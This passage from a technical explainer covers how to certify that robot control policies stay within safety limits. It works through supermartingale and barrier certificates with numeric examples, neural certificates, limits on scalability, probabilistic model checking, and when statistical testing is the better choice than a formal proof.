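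A quantity that doesn't rise on average is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the rule behind the betting tests, a supermartingale that starts at 1 or less and never goes negative will ever reach 1/ε with probability at most ε. V must reach that level for the robot to enter an unsafe state, so p is at most ε, with no limit on the horizon. The fourth condition also ensures that a robot that stays safe eventually reaches its goal.

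The robot with the 0.001 chance of disaster shows how to check the conditions. For ε = 2%, let V be 1 while the robot is working, 0 when it has finished and 50 after a disaster. The average value after one step is

0.001 × 50 + 0.099 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95,

which is below 1, so the certificate is valid. If the chance of disaster is 0.002, the average is 0.1 + 0.899 = 0.999, which is still below 1. The same function therefore proves the 2% limit for the whole range from 0.0005 to 0.002. For ε = 0.5%, V would have to be 200 after a disaster, and the average would be 1.1 with the original numbers. This attempt fails, as it should, because the true p is 1%.

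A single formula can also cover infinitely many states. The earlier random walk starts ten steps from a cliff. Suppose the agent now moves towards the cliff with probability 0.4 and away with probability 0.6. At a distance of k steps, let V = 1.5^(10−k). The average after one step is 0.6V/1.5 + 0.4 × 1.5V = V, so V never rises on average. V is 1 at the start and about 57.7 at the cliff, so the agent's chance of ever falling off is at most 1/57.7, or about 1.7%.

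When a neural network controls a complicated robot, a formula for V is too hard to guess, so researchers train a second network to act as V. A verifier then checks the conditions, and if it finds a state that violates one, training continues with that state as an example. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) divide the state space into small cells and use interval bound propagation to bound V in each one. They calculate the average next value of V only at the centre of a cell and require it to be below the lowest value in the cell by a margin. This margin ensures that the condition holds everywhere else in the cell. It is the size of the cell multiplied by a number that reflects how quickly V, the policy and the dynamics can change.

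Strict limits make V very steep. For ε = one in a million, V has to rise from 1 in the starting states to a million in the unsafe ones, and steep functions need tiny cells. Badings and colleagues therefore trained the network to represent the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. In the cliff example, this turns an exponential curve into a straight line. Using this and better estimates of steepness, they proved that policies reach their goal without a violation with probability 99.9999%. Showing by sampling that a policy meets the same one-in-a-million limit would take about 3 million test episodes without a violation.

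The proof requires a known formula for how the system moves and a known distribution for the noise. PAS fits barrier functions to recorded episodes and requires neither, but its guarantees are statistical.

Training a separate network for V may not always be necessary, because many learning algorithms already estimate a value function, which predicts the future reward from each state. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that with a suitable reward, subtracting this function from a constant gives a certificate. So far the result covers only requirements that the policy meets with probability 1, and their experiments used small grid worlds where they could calculate the value function exactly. A value function learned from samples would be approximate, so an engineer would still have to check the conditions in every state.

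### How large a system current methods can handle

Dividing a continuous state space into cells quickly becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. With 100 cells per variable, the four-variable cart that Curcio and colleagues tested needs 100 million cells, and their 12-variable drone needs 10²⁴. Using smaller cells only where the check narrowly passes or fails helps, but the number of cells still grows exponentially.

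Exact answers take a lot of computation, even for single decisions. Marzari and colleagues compare methods that map out all the inputs for which a network chooses an unsafe action. On VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method found about 91% of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds, and a sampling-based method found about as much in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Their comparison used ordinary feedforward networks on fairly simple tasks. Proofs about whole episodes have no standard set of benchmarks. Marzari and colleagues list policies with memory, transformers, teams of agents and rare events over long horizons as open problems.

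Certificates can also be valid but too loose to be useful. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) compares several kinds of certificate on systems with moving obstacles. Certificates that used a single function for the whole episode often proved only a low probability of safety, especially over long horizons, while those that used functions that change over time gave bounds close to the rate of safe runs in simulation. A failed or weak proof is therefore not evidence that a policy is unsafe.

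*StochasticBarrier.jl* (2026) presents a toolbox that finds certificates orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools and with tighter bounds. Larger gains come from special structure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) considers monotone systems, in which starting with more of every quantity never leads to less of any of them later, as with queues in a road network. The certificate for such a system can be monotone too, in which case the engineer has to check it only at a limited number of places on the boundary. This can avoid the exponential growth in the amount of data, but few robots are monotone systems.

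Model checkers for finite systems can handle much larger models. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) uses one to search for policies instead of checking a given one. A logic solver fixes part of a policy, and the model checker calculates the best result that any completion of it could achieve. If that result is too low, the solver discards all the completions at once. The search can also require a single policy to work in every one of a set of environments, without information about which one it is in.

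With a limit of 30 minutes on one processor core, the method solved 262 of 372 problems, compared with 92 for the only other method that could attempt every type of problem. The hardest type required a small decision tree that works in all environments. The method solved 77 of these 112 problems, and the other method solved 24. Many of the models in this hardest group had more than 20,000 states, and some of those in the simpler problems had over a million.

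In one problem, a robot has to collect four rocks from a six-by-six grid without knowing where they are. The solution is a decision tree with only five nodes. The robot slips to its left 10% of the time, and the tree uses these slips to move it in a spiral through the whole grid.

The search can also prove that no decision tree of a given size meets the requirement. But it works only for finite models with known probabilities, and it produces decision trees and other small controllers, not neural networks.

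### Errors in the model and in the rule

Supporters of formal proof argue that testing can't rule out failures that don't appear in the sample. If the hidden fault comes from a timing error in software that the engineer has modelled exactly, a model checker will find it however rare it is, while a test will probably miss it. But if the fault comes from a loose cable that nobody put in the model, the proof will miss it too and may imply that the robot never fails. A test on the real robot would still have a 4.5% chance of revealing it.

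A proof also covers only the rule as written. If the robot and obstacle in the grid problem are in adjacent cells and swap places, they pass through each other, but a model checker would count this as safe because they never share a cell. A simple count of violations would also miss the collision, though someone watching the test episodes might notice it. Wan and colleagues' warning about physical assumptions applies equally to the rule and to estimates of the robot's state.

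Sampling works without equations for a policy of any size, in any simulator or on the real robot. Over a fixed horizon, it requires only independent episodes from the right distribution. For a limit of 1%, sampling is usually the better choice because running 459 episodes is easier than constructing a proof. A proof is worth the effort when the limit is too strict to test, when the system has no fixed horizon, or when the policy has to be safe from every starting state, but it also requires a model that the engineer has good reason to trust.

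Sampling can test the model behind a proof. If a model gives a violation probability p of 1% per episode and 459 real episodes contain 11 or more violations, something in the model is probably wrong. The check is much weaker for strict limits. If a proof gives p as one in a million, 459 episodes should contain no violations, but that result would be almost as likely if p were one in 10,000.

Sampling can also supply a missing model. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict how the system moves and put conformal margins around its predictions. They then calculate every state the system could reach within those margins over a finite horizon. If the margins hold throughout 99% of episodes and every calculated state is safe, at least 99% of episodes are safe. The method also allows for uncertainty about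 the starting states. In seven control tasks, including lane following and drone flight, their policies had the strongest provable guarantees of the methods compared and still earned high rewards.

A proof built on 99% margins can't show that p is below 1%, no matter how precise the rest of the calculation is. An engineer who only wants to check a frozen policy against a 1% limit would get a similar result from an ordinary test, which has fewer steps that could go wrong. Ma and colleagues' approach is more useful during training, because it lets them adjust the policy to extend the horizon over which they can prove it safe.

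The most promising combination uses a proof for the part of the problem the engineer understands and data for the rest. Suppose a certificate shows that a delivery drone has at most a 0.1% chance of a violation per flight as long as the wind stays below 15 metres per second. The engineer then only needs to estimate how often the wind is stronger. If none of 3,000 independent flight times in the weather records exceeds the limit, then with 95% confidence the chance of such wind is at most 0.1%, and p, the overall chance of a violation per flight, is at most 0.2%. Showing this by testing alone would take about 1,500 flights without a violation, whereas the weather records already exist.
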